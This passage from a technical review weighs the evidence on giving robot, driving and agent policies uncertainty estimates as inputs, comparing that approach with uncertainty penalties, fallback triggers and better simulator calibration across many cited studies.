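An exact flag is the most favourable case for conditioning. Suppose that a car ahead is missing from the image 10% of the time. A realistic fault detector might flag 80% of these cases and 5% of the others. A car would then be missing 64% of the time when the flag is up and 2.3% of the time when it is down. A policy trained with an exact flag learns that a lowered flag means a correct image, so it leaves no margin for that 2.3%. Because a policy can learn to leave this margin if it trains with the imperfect detector, the training input should come from the same estimator that the policy will use on the road, including its errors.

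One common estimator is a network that predicts its own error. For each quantity y, it outputs a prediction ŷ and a variance σ², and training minimises

(y − ŷ)²/2σ² + ½ log σ²

If the prediction is wrong by 2, the loss is 2.00 for σ = 1, 1.19 for σ = 2, and 1.51 for σ = 4. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so the network learns to output a large σ for the kinds of input it tends to get wrong. Unlike ensemble disagreement, this *predicted variance* mainly captures noise and missing information in the observation. The network learns σ from errors on its training data, so σ may be wrong for a held-out type of scenario.

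### A robot that declines to step forward

In *Learning a Risk-Averse Locomotion Policy from Uncertainty Estimates*, Brunner, Miki and colleagues gave a four-legged robot called ANYmal an estimate of how reliable its perception of the ground is. The robot maps the terrain with depth cameras and combines this map with what it senses through its legs to form an internal estimate of its surroundings.

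A teacher policy first learned to walk in simulation with perfect knowledge of the terrain. A student policy then learned to copy the teacher from noisy sensor readings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the student's behaviour.

The student makes M predictions of the same terrain, using an ensemble with dropout. Its total uncertainty is the variance among the predictions plus the average of the variances that the networks predict for themselves:

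Var(ŷ) ≈ [(1/M) Σ ŷₘ² − ((1/M) Σ ŷₘ)²] + (1/M) Σ σₘ²

For example, suppose three predictions of the height of the ground ahead are −2, 0 and 2 centimetres, each with a predicted variance σₘ² of 9. The variance among them is 2.7, so the total variance is 11.7, which gives a standard deviation of 3.4 centimetres. If the cameras can't see past the edge of a drop, the predictions may all be for flat ground, but σₘ² can still be large.

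The comparison isolates the effect of the uncertainty estimate well, because the baseline has the same architecture and three training stages but doesn't receive the estimate. In simulation, each policy controlled a robot walking towards a goal, with a patch in the way where the terrain readings were noisy. Brunner and colleagues counted how often the robot stayed out of the patch in 20 attempts at each noise level. Under the conditioned policy, it began staying out at lower noise levels than under the baseline. It also slowed down, took shorter steps, and sometimes backed away.

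The student learned refusal through reward. After the copying stage alone, it showed little sign of caution, because the teacher it copied always had accurate terrain information and so never needed to be cautious.

However, refusals measure caution, and in this test refusing was the wrong decision. The ground under the noisy patch was flat, so the robot gave up a goal it could have reached safely. The experiment doesn't include results for falls or completed journeys on ground that mixes dangerous and harmless noisy patches. The noise also never exceeded its highest level in training.

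The tests on a real robot are stronger evidence that the uncertainty estimate is useful, though they cover only the policy conditioned on it. When the robot stood on a box whose edges hid the floor below, it did not walk off when commanded to. With tape over its front camera, it would not walk forward until the side cameras had captured the ground ahead. Brunner and colleagues hope that later versions will turn to look at unknown areas, which would make more use of the estimate than stopping does.

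### Robots among moving obstacles

*Learning Resilient Behaviors for Navigation Under Uncertainty* (Fan, Long and colleagues, 2019) tested wheeled robots with a fault that was absent from training. The robots learned to reach a goal without hitting one another. Each robot scans its surroundings with a laser, and a network with memory predicts the next scan and a variance for each of its points. The policy receives the current scan, the prediction and the variances.

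In training, the laser covered 180 degrees. In the test, 20 robots shared a space of 12 by 12 metres while the experimenters cut the laser's working field of view to 150, 120, 90 or 60 degrees and overwrote the missing readings with a small fixed value. At every setting, the policy with uncertainty estimates succeeded more often and collided less often than a baseline without them. Its advantage in success rate grew as the field of view shrank, but at 60 degrees it got stuck more often than the baseline.

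This is closer to a held-out scenario than anything in the CARLA study, but the two policies differed in more than the uncertainty input. The uncertainty estimate also sets how random the robot's actions are. A robot with very random steering will sometimes hit an obstacle it aims to pass by half a metre, so it learns to aim wider wherever uncertainty is high. Late in training, the reward also favours predictable actions, which pushes the robot away from uncertain areas altogether. Fan and colleagues don't report a policy with the uncertainty input but without this link between uncertainty and randomness.

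They also tested a robot with an obstacle that never gave way, unlike the obstacles in training. Without the uncertainty input, the robot acted as though the obstacle would avoid it, braked too late, and was hit. With the input, it steered around the obstacle, and it steered wider still when the researchers doubled the uncertainty estimate but kept the surroundings the same. But with the doubled estimate, the robot hesitated at the entrance to a narrow corridor and never went in. An estimate that is too high can therefore stop a robot from doing its job even when its route is clear.

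Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, separate the input from the other uses of uncertainty more clearly. Their robot crosses a crowd while predicting where each pedestrian will walk. It estimates how wrong each prediction may be by checking earlier predictions against what the pedestrian then did. The estimate δ changes after each check:

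δ ← δ − γ(α − err)

Here err is 1 if the error exceeded δ (a miss) and 0 if it didn't, α is the permitted rate of misses, and γ is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 5 centimetres, a miss raises δ by 4.5 centimetres and a success lowers it by 0.5. These changes balance when there are nine successes for every miss, so δ settles near a value that covers 90% of errors. If pedestrians start to walk less predictably, δ rises within a few steps. The full method runs several of these estimators with different values of γ and favours whichever has been most accurate.

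| | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 92.7% ± 1.5 | 7.3% ± 1.5 |
| With δ as an input | 94.1% ± 1.2 | 5.9% ± 1.2 |
| With δ as an input and a constraint | 96.9% ± 0.7 | 2.9% ± 0.6 |

During training, the constraint in the last row limits how far the robot may intrude into circles around the pedestrians' current and predicted positions. The circles around predicted positions grow with δ. Adding δ to the observation reduced collisions by 1.4 percentage points, which is within the error ranges, and adding the constraint reduced them by another three points. So the input may have helped, but using the same estimate to shape training helped more. But the robot also took longer to reach its goal, by about 4% with the input alone and 36% with both.

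Yao and colleagues then changed the crowd in three ways, making pedestrians walk faster, follow a different movement rule, or walk in groups. The full method kept a high success rate while competing methods got much worse. This is good evidence that some use of uncertainty can help in unfamiliar crowds, but the full method includes the constraint, so we can't tell whether the input helped.

Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had tried a similar idea two years earlier in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*. They added a conformal error threshold to a policy's observation and trained the policy with reinforcement learning. They also used the threshold to switch between a fast policy and a safe one. Their approach did better than five baselines in simulated driving and on a real four-legged robot, but these comparisons are between whole methods, so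 they don't isolate the effect of adding the threshold to the observation.

### Predicting what other drivers intend

Giving a policy predictions can make it bolder if it trusts them too much. *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes UAMP, a method for self-driving cars that share multi-lane roads with human drivers. A network predicts how likely each nearby driver is to keep going, speed up, slow down, or change lane to the left or right, and the policy receives these probabilities.

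UAMP also calculates how uncertain the predictions are by averaging the entropy of each nearby driver's probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, with more weight on closer drivers. This average, ε, makes the values used in training more pessimistic by shifting up to ε of the probability towards the worst thing the other drivers could do. The policy does not receive ε as an input.

Suppose one nearby driver has a 90% chance of staying in lane, which is worth 10 to the policy, and a 10% chance of cutting in, which is worth −10. The ordinary expected value is 8. The entropy is 0.33, so UAMP treats the chance of cutting in as 43%, and the expected value falls to 1.5. If the predictor had given a 99% chance of staying in lane, the entropy would be only 0.06, and the expected value would fall from 9.8 to 8.7. UAMP therefore corrects a confident but wrong prediction very little. Ensembles have the same weakness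 when all their members make the same mistake.

Cheng and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions. Adding the predictions to the observation raised speeds and shortened journeys, but when training used ordinary values, fewer cars arrived safely and the ride became rougher. Replacing these with pessimistic values reduced collisions and kept most of the gain in speed.

This comparison measures the effect of a change to training, not the effect of giving the policy uncertainty as an input, because the version without pessimistic values still receives the probabilities. To isolate the effect of that input, Cheng and colleagues would need to compare a policy that receives the full probabilities with one that receives only each driver's most likely action. Two of the rival methods do treat predictions as certain, and they completed between 91% and 100% of episodes, but they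 differ from UAMP in other ways.

UAMP and a simple rule-based method for following other cars both completed every episode on two-, three- and four-lane roads, which suggests that these roads were too easy to show much about safety in rare scenarios. UAMP's advantages over the rule-based method were smoother driving and mostly shorter journeys.

### A planner that learned from recorded driving

UncAD is a driving planner that doesn't use reinforcement learning. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained it on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. It draws a map of the road from camera images and plans a path across it. It also estimates the uncertainty of every point on the map, so the planner receives the estimated position of a kerb and a measure of how far off that position may be.

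| | Planned paths that collide | Planned paths that leave the road |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 0.23% | 1.39% |
| With map uncertainty as an input | 0.25% | 1.01% |
| Also choosing among several candidate paths | 0.19% | 1.06% |
| Also rejecting paths near likely collisions or uncertain edges | 0.17% | 0.80% |

The input alone reduced the share of paths that left the road by 27% but didn't reduce collisions. This is plausible, since uncertainty about a kerb should help a planner avoid the kerb but gives no information about other cars. The final row's improvement comes from a hand-written rule that gives a score of zero to any path that runs too close to an uncertain edge. A version of the rule that checked only for collisions left the off-road figure at 1.06%, so the uncertainty check probably accounts for the drop to 0.80%.

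Even the second row doesn't completely isolate the effect of the input. Yang and colleagues had to change how the map network trains to produce the estimates, which may have altered the map as well. The planner also learned from recordings of human drivers, so it was never trained on the results of its own plans. It could only learn how people had driven where the map was uncertain, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy could learn that driving near an uncertain kerb leads to trouble.

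### A language model with a file of unknown format

The same question arises for language models that act in several steps. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent based on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to answer questions about data files. The agent doesn't know how a file is formatted, for example whether commas or tabs separate the columns. It can test one feature of the format at a time, or guess the format, write code and see whether it works. Each test or attempt multiplies the final reward by a factor of at most 1. If the factor for a test is 0.8, checking all three unknown features leaves at most 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 of the reward.

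File names contain clues to the format. A small separate network learned to estimate the probability of each format from the name. One version of the agent received these probabilities in its instructions, while the other received only the name. The objection that an input computed from the observation adds no information applies here, because both versions had the same clues.

The probabilities still helped slightly, with an average reward of 0.268 with them and 0.259 without. The researchers varied the penalty for running code relative to the penalty for testing. The gain was statistically significant in the two settings where the relative penalty for code was low, but not in the two where it was high. The agent without probabilities had learned to test something first every time, whatever the penalties, while the agent with them sometimes ran code straight away, more often when the relative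 penalty for code was low.

Much of the gain may have come from knowing which format was most likely, rather than how likely it was. Ding and colleagues also tested a fixed rule that always ran code first, using the most probable format. The trained agent's reward was not significantly higher than the rule's in three of the four penalty settings. The agent was clearly better only when the penalty for running code was highest, which is when it matters most whether a guess has a 50% or a 90% chance of being right. This resembles the earlier finding that a robot's single best guess about its environment often works as well as a full belief.

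The same generator produced the training and test files, and their names used the same 16 combinations of clues, so the experiment didn't test unfamiliar formats. But the researchers did vary the quality of the probabilities.

| Probabilities given to the agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| From the trained network | 0.269 |
| From the trained network, with 40% of predictions altered | 0.251 |
| Equal for every format | 0.251 |
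| 95% on a wrong format | 0.203 |

The agent that never received probabilities scored 0.259, higher than every row except the first. The reward declines smoothly as the probabilities get worse, which is why Ding and colleagues describe their method as tolerant of errors. But even moderately bad probabilities turned a small gain into a small loss, and the loss from confidently wrong ones was about six times the gain from good ones. Equal probabilities contain no false information about the file, but they also left the agent slightly worse off than having none.

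## Using uncertainty as a penalty or a trigger instead

An uncertainty estimate can make a policy safer without being one of its inputs. In Yao and colleagues' crowd experiment, adding a training constraint based on the estimate reduced collisions more than adding the estimate as an input did. A developer can also leave the estimate out of the inputs and either subtract it from the reward during training or trigger a fallback on the road when it is high.

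### Penalties during training

Uncertainty penalties matter most when a policy trains inside a learned world model, because training otherwise favours actions whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) showed how severe this problem can be in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*. They trained a world model on 45 minutes of motorway traffic-camera recordings, then trained driving policies inside it. One policy minimised only the predicted cost of getting too close to other cars or drifting out of its lane. Another minimised the same cost plus a penalty for the model's uncertainty, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout.

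| | Predicted cost | Model uncertainty | Average distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.05 | 1,081.2 | 14.9 m | 0% |
| With the penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 m | 73.5% |

The unpenalised policy had the lower predicted cost, but that prediction was worthless because the policy's actions led to situations unlike anything in the recordings. A car that held its speed and direction succeeded in 16% of the tests. Comparing the policies with and without the penalty isolates its effect well, but the test cars came from the same stretch of motorway as the training cars, so they were new samples of a familiar type.

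Two general algorithms for offline reinforcement learning followed. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) replaced the reward r with r − λu, where u measures the world model's uncertainty about the result of an action. They justified the penalty by showing that a policy's return in the real environment is at least as high as its penalised return in the model, if λ is large enough and u is never smaller than the model's true error. They measured that error as the distance between the predicted and actual probabilities of the next state.

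For rewards of up to 1 and a discount of 0.99, the proof uses a λ of 99, so an error of 0.01 would cancel almost all of the best possible reward for a step. Neural networks also don't provide a guaranteed u, so in practice the developer chooses λ. The bound also applies to the environment that produced the recordings, and a held-out scenario may work differently.

In practice, *MOPO* set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted for its own output, so it also penalised situations that were familiar but random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, gives a different measure, ensemble disagreement, as the typical choice for methods of this kind.

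The penalty raised returns when simulated robots had to learn a new task from recordings of running forwards. It raised the average return from 14 to 2,531 when a four-legged robot had to run at a 30-degree angle, and from 2,971 to 4,017 when a two-legged robot had to jump. Both tasks required new movements, but the physics was the same as in the recordings. The penalty also raised the average score on 11 of 12 standard datasets. On the other, which came from a one-legged hopping robot, it lowered the score from 56 to 24.

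*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard cutoff. It trains four world models and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. When this distance exceeds a threshold the developer tunes, the imagined episode moves to a permanent state called HALT, where every step earns a reward of −κ. Without this cutoff, returns could rise at first and then fall after a few hundred rounds of training, as the policy came to rely on the model's errors.

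Yu and colleagues point out that their gradual penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states, which HALT prevents. Kidambi and colleagues' algorithm still averaged 64 on the 12 datasets, compared with 37 for *MOPO*, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways. More recently, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the gradual penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

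### A policy that never receives the estimate

An example shows how a penalty still affects a policy after training. Suppose a world model has learned from drivers who always waited for long gaps at a junction. A policy training inside the model can either pull into a short gap or wait for a long one.

| | Predicted return | u | Penalised return (λ = 1) | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull into a short gap | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
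| Wait for a long gap | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a penalty, the policy learns to pull into short gaps, but with λ above about 0.26 it learns to wait. The developer can then switch off the ensemble, because the policy follows a fixed rule about gaps that doesn't depend on u.

Suppose a car approaches at 20 metres per second, from far enough away that the gap looks long, and the policy goes. The members of an ensemble running on the policy's own car might disagree strongly about this situation, but the policy has no access to their disagreement.

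Adding such cars to the imagined training episodes might not help. If u is 0.4 whether the policy goes or waits, the penalty lowers both returns by the same amount and doesn't change the choice. With a hard cutoff, both actions lead to HALT, so neither is better.

A penalty therefore works best for unfamiliar situations that the policy's own actions would create, such as squeezing into a gap that no recorded driver took. It helps much less with situations that others create, such as a speeding driver or a horse in the road. It may still help indirectly there, because a policy that has learned to wait for long gaps has more room for error. Yu and colleagues warn that a policy may behave unpredictably in a scenario it has not seen, unless the uncertainty estimates are reliable that far from the data.

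Penalties also discourage actions that would have turned out well. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, argue that a penalty gives up any improvement that lies beyond the model's data, so they widen the data instead. In simulation, they let partly trained drivers make mistakes, and they also deliberately disturb the car's actions. They let each failure play out, and an expert policy labels every state with the action it would have taken. The world model can then learn what mistakes lead to, and the planner penalises predicted collisions rather than uncertainty.

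SAFER completed an average of 95% of each route on a standard set in CARLA, the highest of the methods Qu and colleagues compared. It also had the highest reward in a second simulator, in both ordinary and dangerous traffic. These results compare whole driving systems, so they don't show how much performance an uncertainty penalty would have sacrificed. The initial data also still lack any kind of failure that no driver or disturbance produces.

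### Planners that weigh disagreement

A planner can apply the penalty at the moment of decision, so that the current uncertainty affects what it does. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, built a planner of this kind for a simulated robot that has to avoid a moving obstacle. At each step, the robot considers 11 short movements in different directions. Five networks, each run 20 times with dropout, predict the probability p that a movement ends in a collision. The robot picks the movement with the lowest value of

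200 × Var(p) + 25 × E(p) + 2t

where E(p) is the average prediction, Var(p) is the variance of the predictions, and t is the estimated time to the goal.

Suppose five predictions for a left turn are all 0.1, while those for a right turn are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.4. The right turn has the lower average, 0.08, but its variance is 0.0256. If t is the same for both, the left turn scores 2.5 and the right turn 7.1, so the robot picks the lower score and goes left. The robot's designers chose the three weights behind these scores, but a conditioned policy would learn its own trade-off from reward.

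The baseline was the same robot, trained and tested with a variance weight of zero. Lütjens and colleagues introduced four faults that were absent from training: noisy readings, randomly missing readings, hidden obstacle positions and hidden obstacle speeds. The uncertainty-aware robot collided less often than the baseline under every fault except missing readings, where the two collided about equally often. The size of the rise in uncertainty was a poor guide to how much the variance term helped. Uncertainty reached five times its training level with missing readings, but only doubled with noisy readings.

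In a further test, the robot faced obstacles that don't cooperate to avoid a collision, after training with obstacles that do. The uncertainty estimate did not rise significantly, so it was not useful for making the planner more careful.

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained a planner by imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, using demonstrations from CARLA's autopilot in one simulated town. They tested it on CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks with road features absent from training, including hills, roundabouts and turns at unusual angles.

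Their method, *robust imitative planning*, uses several networks that each score a possible path by how likely the autopilot is to take it. The planner can judge a path by its lowest score or by the average of the logarithms of its scores. The table shows how often each version reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation.

| Score used for each path | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
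|---|---|---|---|
| From a single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Highest from any network | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average of the logarithms | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Lowest from any network | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Using the highest score was no better overall than using a single network, so the improvement came from how the planner combined the scores, not just from having several networks. Averaging the logarithms of the scores worked about as well as taking the lowest score, probably because it also heavily penalises a path that one network rates very poorly. For example, if three networks score one path at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, and all score another at 0.3, the planner chooses the second path under either rule.

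This is fairly good evidence that acting on disagreement can help with road types missing from training. However, the error ranges for unusual turns overlap, and even the best version failed on more than half of the roundabouts.

### Switching to a fallback

When every path looks doubtful, a car can hand over control instead of choosing the least bad option. In a second version of their method, Filos and colleagues made the car request a demonstration from an expert (the CARLA autopilot) whenever disagreement exceeded a threshold. They used validation data to set the threshold for a chosen rate of missed dangers. The success rate on the hardest CARNOVEL tasks rose with the number of demonstrations, but the car also trained on each one, so the result combines the effects of the trigger and of new data about the held-out roads.

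In the junction studies, Hoel and colleagues (2020) tested a trigger that makes the car give way when uncertainty is high. It removed all collisions in familiar traffic and almost all collisions when other cars drove faster than in training. The rule also allowed harder braking, which may explain some of the improvement.

The 2021 study kept the same braking limit for the policy and the fallback. Hoel and colleagues call their design an ensemble quantile network. Each of its ten networks predicts the whole range of possible returns. The spread within that range measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread among the ten networks' averages measures epistemic uncertainty. When either exceeds its threshold, a 12-metre truck stops before the junction if it still can and otherwise follows the policy's action. The table shows results in familiar traffic, averaged over five training runs.

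| Aleatoric threshold | Epistemic threshold | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Adding the epistemic threshold removed the last collisions and increased the time by less than two seconds, whereas removing them by tightening the aleatoric threshold increased it by 24 seconds.

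For the held-out test, Hoel and colleagues used an ensemble that estimates only epistemic uncertainty. They raised the maximum speed of the crossing cars from 15 to as much as 25 metres per second. Without a trigger, collisions increased significantly. Lowering the trigger's uncertainty threshold reduced collisions to almost zero, but more episodes ran out of time. This is the clearest evidence that an uncertainty estimate can prevent collisions in a held-out scenario, and the policy did not receive that estimate as an input.

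The same study allows a comparison between caution learned in training and a trigger added afterwards. A single network with ordinary training collided in 1.7% of episodes and took 33 seconds to cross. Training it to maximise the average of its worst 10% of outcomes cut collisions to 0.2% but increased the crossing time to 45 seconds. Adding an aleatoric threshold of 2.0 to the ordinarily trained network also cut collisions to 0.2%, with a crossing time of 39 seconds. The trigger was therefore as safe and faster, though only in familiar traffic and at one of several thresholds tested.

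### Asking a language model or an expert

More recent studies replace the simple fallback with a more capable source of help. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) used FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. They trained a policy with PPO on 100 maps and tested it on others. In their method, PACT, a small language model proposes a plan, and a simulation checks that it is safe and complete. If the policy's uncertainty exceeds a threshold chosen on separate validation maps, the agent waits for the plan.

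| Average reward | 6 × 6 map | Slippery 6 × 6 map | 8 × 8 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Language model alone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| ASK: advice on single uncertain steps | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| PACT: a checked plan | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

ASK, an earlier method, also uses an uncertainty trigger, but it queries the language model for one move at a time and doesn't check a full plan. ASK scored below the plain PPO policy on all three kinds of map, although Gavenski and colleagues describe its selective querying as beneficial. A trigger can make a policy worse if the fallback is less reliable than the policy.

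PACT's advantage may come more from its plans than from its uncertainty trigger. Planning starts at the first observation, and the agent follows a finished plan even when its uncertainty is low. On the 8 × 8 maps, the language model supplied 81% of the moves. PACT also has a hand-written simulation of the game, which the PPO policy lacks. A self-driving car has no equally reliable way to check a plan when another driver behaves in a new way.

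A trigger can also operate during training. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an expert takes over driving from the learning policy for a short period when the policy's epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty is high compared with recent values. A period without advice follows, so that the policy doesn't come to depend on the expert. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, this raised the success rate by 5–7% over the same learning algorithm without advice.

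The threshold is a fixed percentile of recent uncertainty, so it adapts as the policy learns. This is convenient in training but could be dangerous on the road. If a car entered an unfamiliar town and its uncertainty stayed high, the threshold would rise and the trigger would fire less often, even though the town was no safer.

Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, also used a temporary trigger. They trained a second policy to correct a robot's existing one, at first only where the existing policy's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The threshold then decayed to zero, so the second policy came to make corrections everywhere. Their robots learned faster, but the finished system no longer used uncertainty to decide when to intervene.

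### Triggers compared with conditioning

In simple cases, a trigger can match conditioning. In the earlier junction example, the unconditioned policy always goes when the crash penalty C is 10. Adding a trigger that makes it slow down when the warning is high gives the same success and crash rates as conditioning, without retraining. When C is 20, the unconditioned policy always slows down, so the trigger changes nothing and the policy still succeeds far less often than the conditioned one. A trigger that only adds caution can't correct a policy that is too cautious when uncertainty is low.

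Triggers are also easier to audit than policies that take uncertainty as an input. An engineer can record every override, test the fallback separately, and adjust the threshold without changing the policy. A conditioned policy's response to uncertainty depends on all of its weights and on the rest of the observation, so the engineer has to test many combinations of uncertainty and other inputs.

A trigger's main weakness is that it may fire too late for the fallback to work. Hoel and colleagues' truck travels at up to 15 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared, so it needs up to 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop. If uncertainty crosses the threshold 30 metres from the junction when the truck is at full speed, the truck can't stop in time, and the policy that the trigger was meant to override stays in control. A conditioned policy could learn to slow down at a moderate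 u, before u reached the threshold. If it had slowed to 10 metres per second, the truck would need only 16.7 metres to stop.

Lütjens and colleagues point out that stopping isn't always safe either, for example on a motorway. They also criticise sudden switches to a safety controller for making a car uncomfortable to ride in and hard for others to predict. A fixed rule also doesn't specify what to do after the switch. If u stays high, a truck whose only fallback is to stop will wait until time runs out.

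The policy normally trains as though it will always be in control, so it doesn't learn to avoid situations in which the fallback would fail. A developer could leave the trigger on during training, so that training includes what happens after a switch to the fallback. A small penalty for each override would encourage the policy to slow down before one became necessary. This would require retraining the policy, so the trigger would lose the advantage of working with a policy that is already trained.

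Conditioning has the opposite weakness, because the policy may learn to ignore u if most high readings in training are false alarms. A trigger fires when u is high, regardless of what the policy has learned. Neither method helps if u stays low, as it did for the slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak's study and the uncooperative obstacles in Lütjens and colleagues' study.

None of these studies compares a trigger with a conditioned policy that receives the same uncertainty estimate. Huang and colleagues used one estimate in both ways, but their results don't separate the effects of the two uses. The evidence from speeding drivers therefore supports triggers over doing nothing, but it doesn't show whether a conditioned policy with the same ensemble and brakes would have avoided as many collisions with fewer timeouts.

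## Improving the simulator instead

Improving the simulator may also make a policy safer, without any uncertainty estimate. If the simulator models friction accurately, or includes speeding drivers, ordinary reinforcement learning can teach the policy to cope with them. Unlike an uncertainty input, this approach doesn't require the car to run an ensemble. The policy can also learn a specific response to each hazard, such as steering round a stopped van, whereas a high u only indicates that something is unusual. It can even learn about hazards that leave u low, such as Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor.

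Better training situations may also explain results that researchers credit to uncertainty. If a method uses u to choose training situations and the policy then does better, those situations may account for all of the improvement.

### Varying the simulator's settings

A developer who doesn't know the real friction or mass can train the policy on many values. This is domain randomisation, and its objective is

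max over θ of E[J(π_θ; ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

where ξ is a list of simulator settings, usually redrawn for each episode, p is the distribution they come from, and J is the return of the policy with weights θ. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes an early success from 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

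*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) tested policies on two real machines, a pendulum that swings itself upright and a robot arm that catches a ball in a cup. Policies trained in simulators set to the manufacturers' specifications solved both tasks very well in simulation but failed completely in reality. Policies trained with simulator parameters drawn at random from fixed ranges usually succeeded on the pendulum, but their results varied a lot. Adjusting the ranges after each round of real trials gave the best results. For the pendulum, the average masses and lengths found this way were all within 10% of the specifications, so quite small errors in a simulator can make a policy fail.

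The choice of range also affects performance. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking robot's forward speed was off by 0.20 metres per second with the chosen ranges, 0.27 with wider ones and 0.35 with narrower ones. Very wide ranges can make a policy conservative, because it has to cope with conditions it will never meet.

*Physical AI* (2026) points out that a wide range of simulated values is of little use, even if it contains the true value, when almost no probability lies near that value. For example, if a simulator allows cars at up to 25 metres per second but only one car in a million exceeds 18, the policy learns almost nothing about fast cars.

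### Inferring the settings from real data

Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, replace the guessed range with one inferred from measurements. Their method has five steps.

1. Choose a prior p(θ) over the simulator's settings θ (not the policy weights here), such as friction anywhere between 0.1 and 1.0.
2. Draw many settings, run the simulator with each, and summarise each run as a short list of numbers x, such as how strongly the robot's movements follow its commands.
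3. Train a network q(θ|x) to work backwards from the summary to the settings. It outputs a mixture of bell curves, and training maximises the average of log q(θₙ|xₙ) over the simulated runs.
4. Summarise some real runs in the same way and give the result to the network. Its output approximates the posterior p(θ|x), which covers the settings that could have produced the real data.
5. Train the policy in simulators whose settings come from this posterior.

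The output is a distribution because several settings may fit equally well. When Ramos and colleagues inferred the mass and length of a pole balanced on a cart, a long light pole and a short heavy one were both plausible. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes this ambiguity as a general feature of the problem. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2026) extends the approach to as many as 39 physical parameters. It argues that calibrating to only the best-fitting setting leads to overfitting when the simulator is imperfect and real data are scarce.

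Ramos and colleagues compared policies trained on the posterior with policies trained on the uniform prior. On the pole task, the posterior gave clearly better results, especially at the true mass and length. The uniform prior worked very well when a robot arm pushed a puck to a target, because the policy could keep correcting the puck's position. It did very badly when the arm had to slide the puck to a target out of reach, usually with only one chance.

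The difference arises because the distance a puck slides is inversely proportional to friction. A shove that sends it 50 centimetres at a friction of 0.5 sends it 2.5 metres at 0.1 and 25 centimetres at 1.0, so no single shove suits the whole range. If the posterior narrows the friction range to between 0.45 and 0.55, the same shove sends the puck between 45 and 56 centimetres, which may be close enough.

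Calibration helped most where the policy had no chance to adapt, which is also where a belief revised during the episode is least useful. But the "real" data in these experiments came from the same simulator with hidden settings, so the calibrated simulator could match it perfectly. A real table might be sticky in one corner, and a single friction value can't represent that.

The prior can also exclude the true value, for example if friction is really 0.05 and the range starts at 0.1. *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (2025) addresses this by moving the limits of the range during inference. This can correct the range of an existing parameter, but it can't add something the simulator doesn't model, such as a horse.

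### Recalibrating a learned model

Malik and colleagues ran the most direct test of calibration alone. They corrected the predicted probabilities of world models that predict a range of outcomes, and left the rest of the system unchanged.

Suppose a model's 90th-percentile forecast for tomorrow's sales is 120 units, but past sales stayed below its 90th-percentile forecast on only 75% of days. Recalibration relabels 120 as the 75th percentile and assigns a higher number to the 90th. The correction is estimated from data the model did not train on.

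In one experiment using real sales records, a planner ordered perishable goods for a supermarket chain. Each day, it sampled 5,000 sequences of orders for the next five days, estimated their results with the model, and placed the first order from the best sequence.

| | Original model | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet demand, relative to units shipped | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Waste, relative to units shipped | 1.0% | 2.2% |
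| Units wasted or out of stock | 20,506 | 16,793 |

The total fell by 18% on these figures, although the paper's text puts the improvement at 14%. Waste more than doubled, but the planner had been ordering too little, and the reward counted a wasted unit and a missing one equally. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the recalibrated system matched the previous best method using half as much experience.

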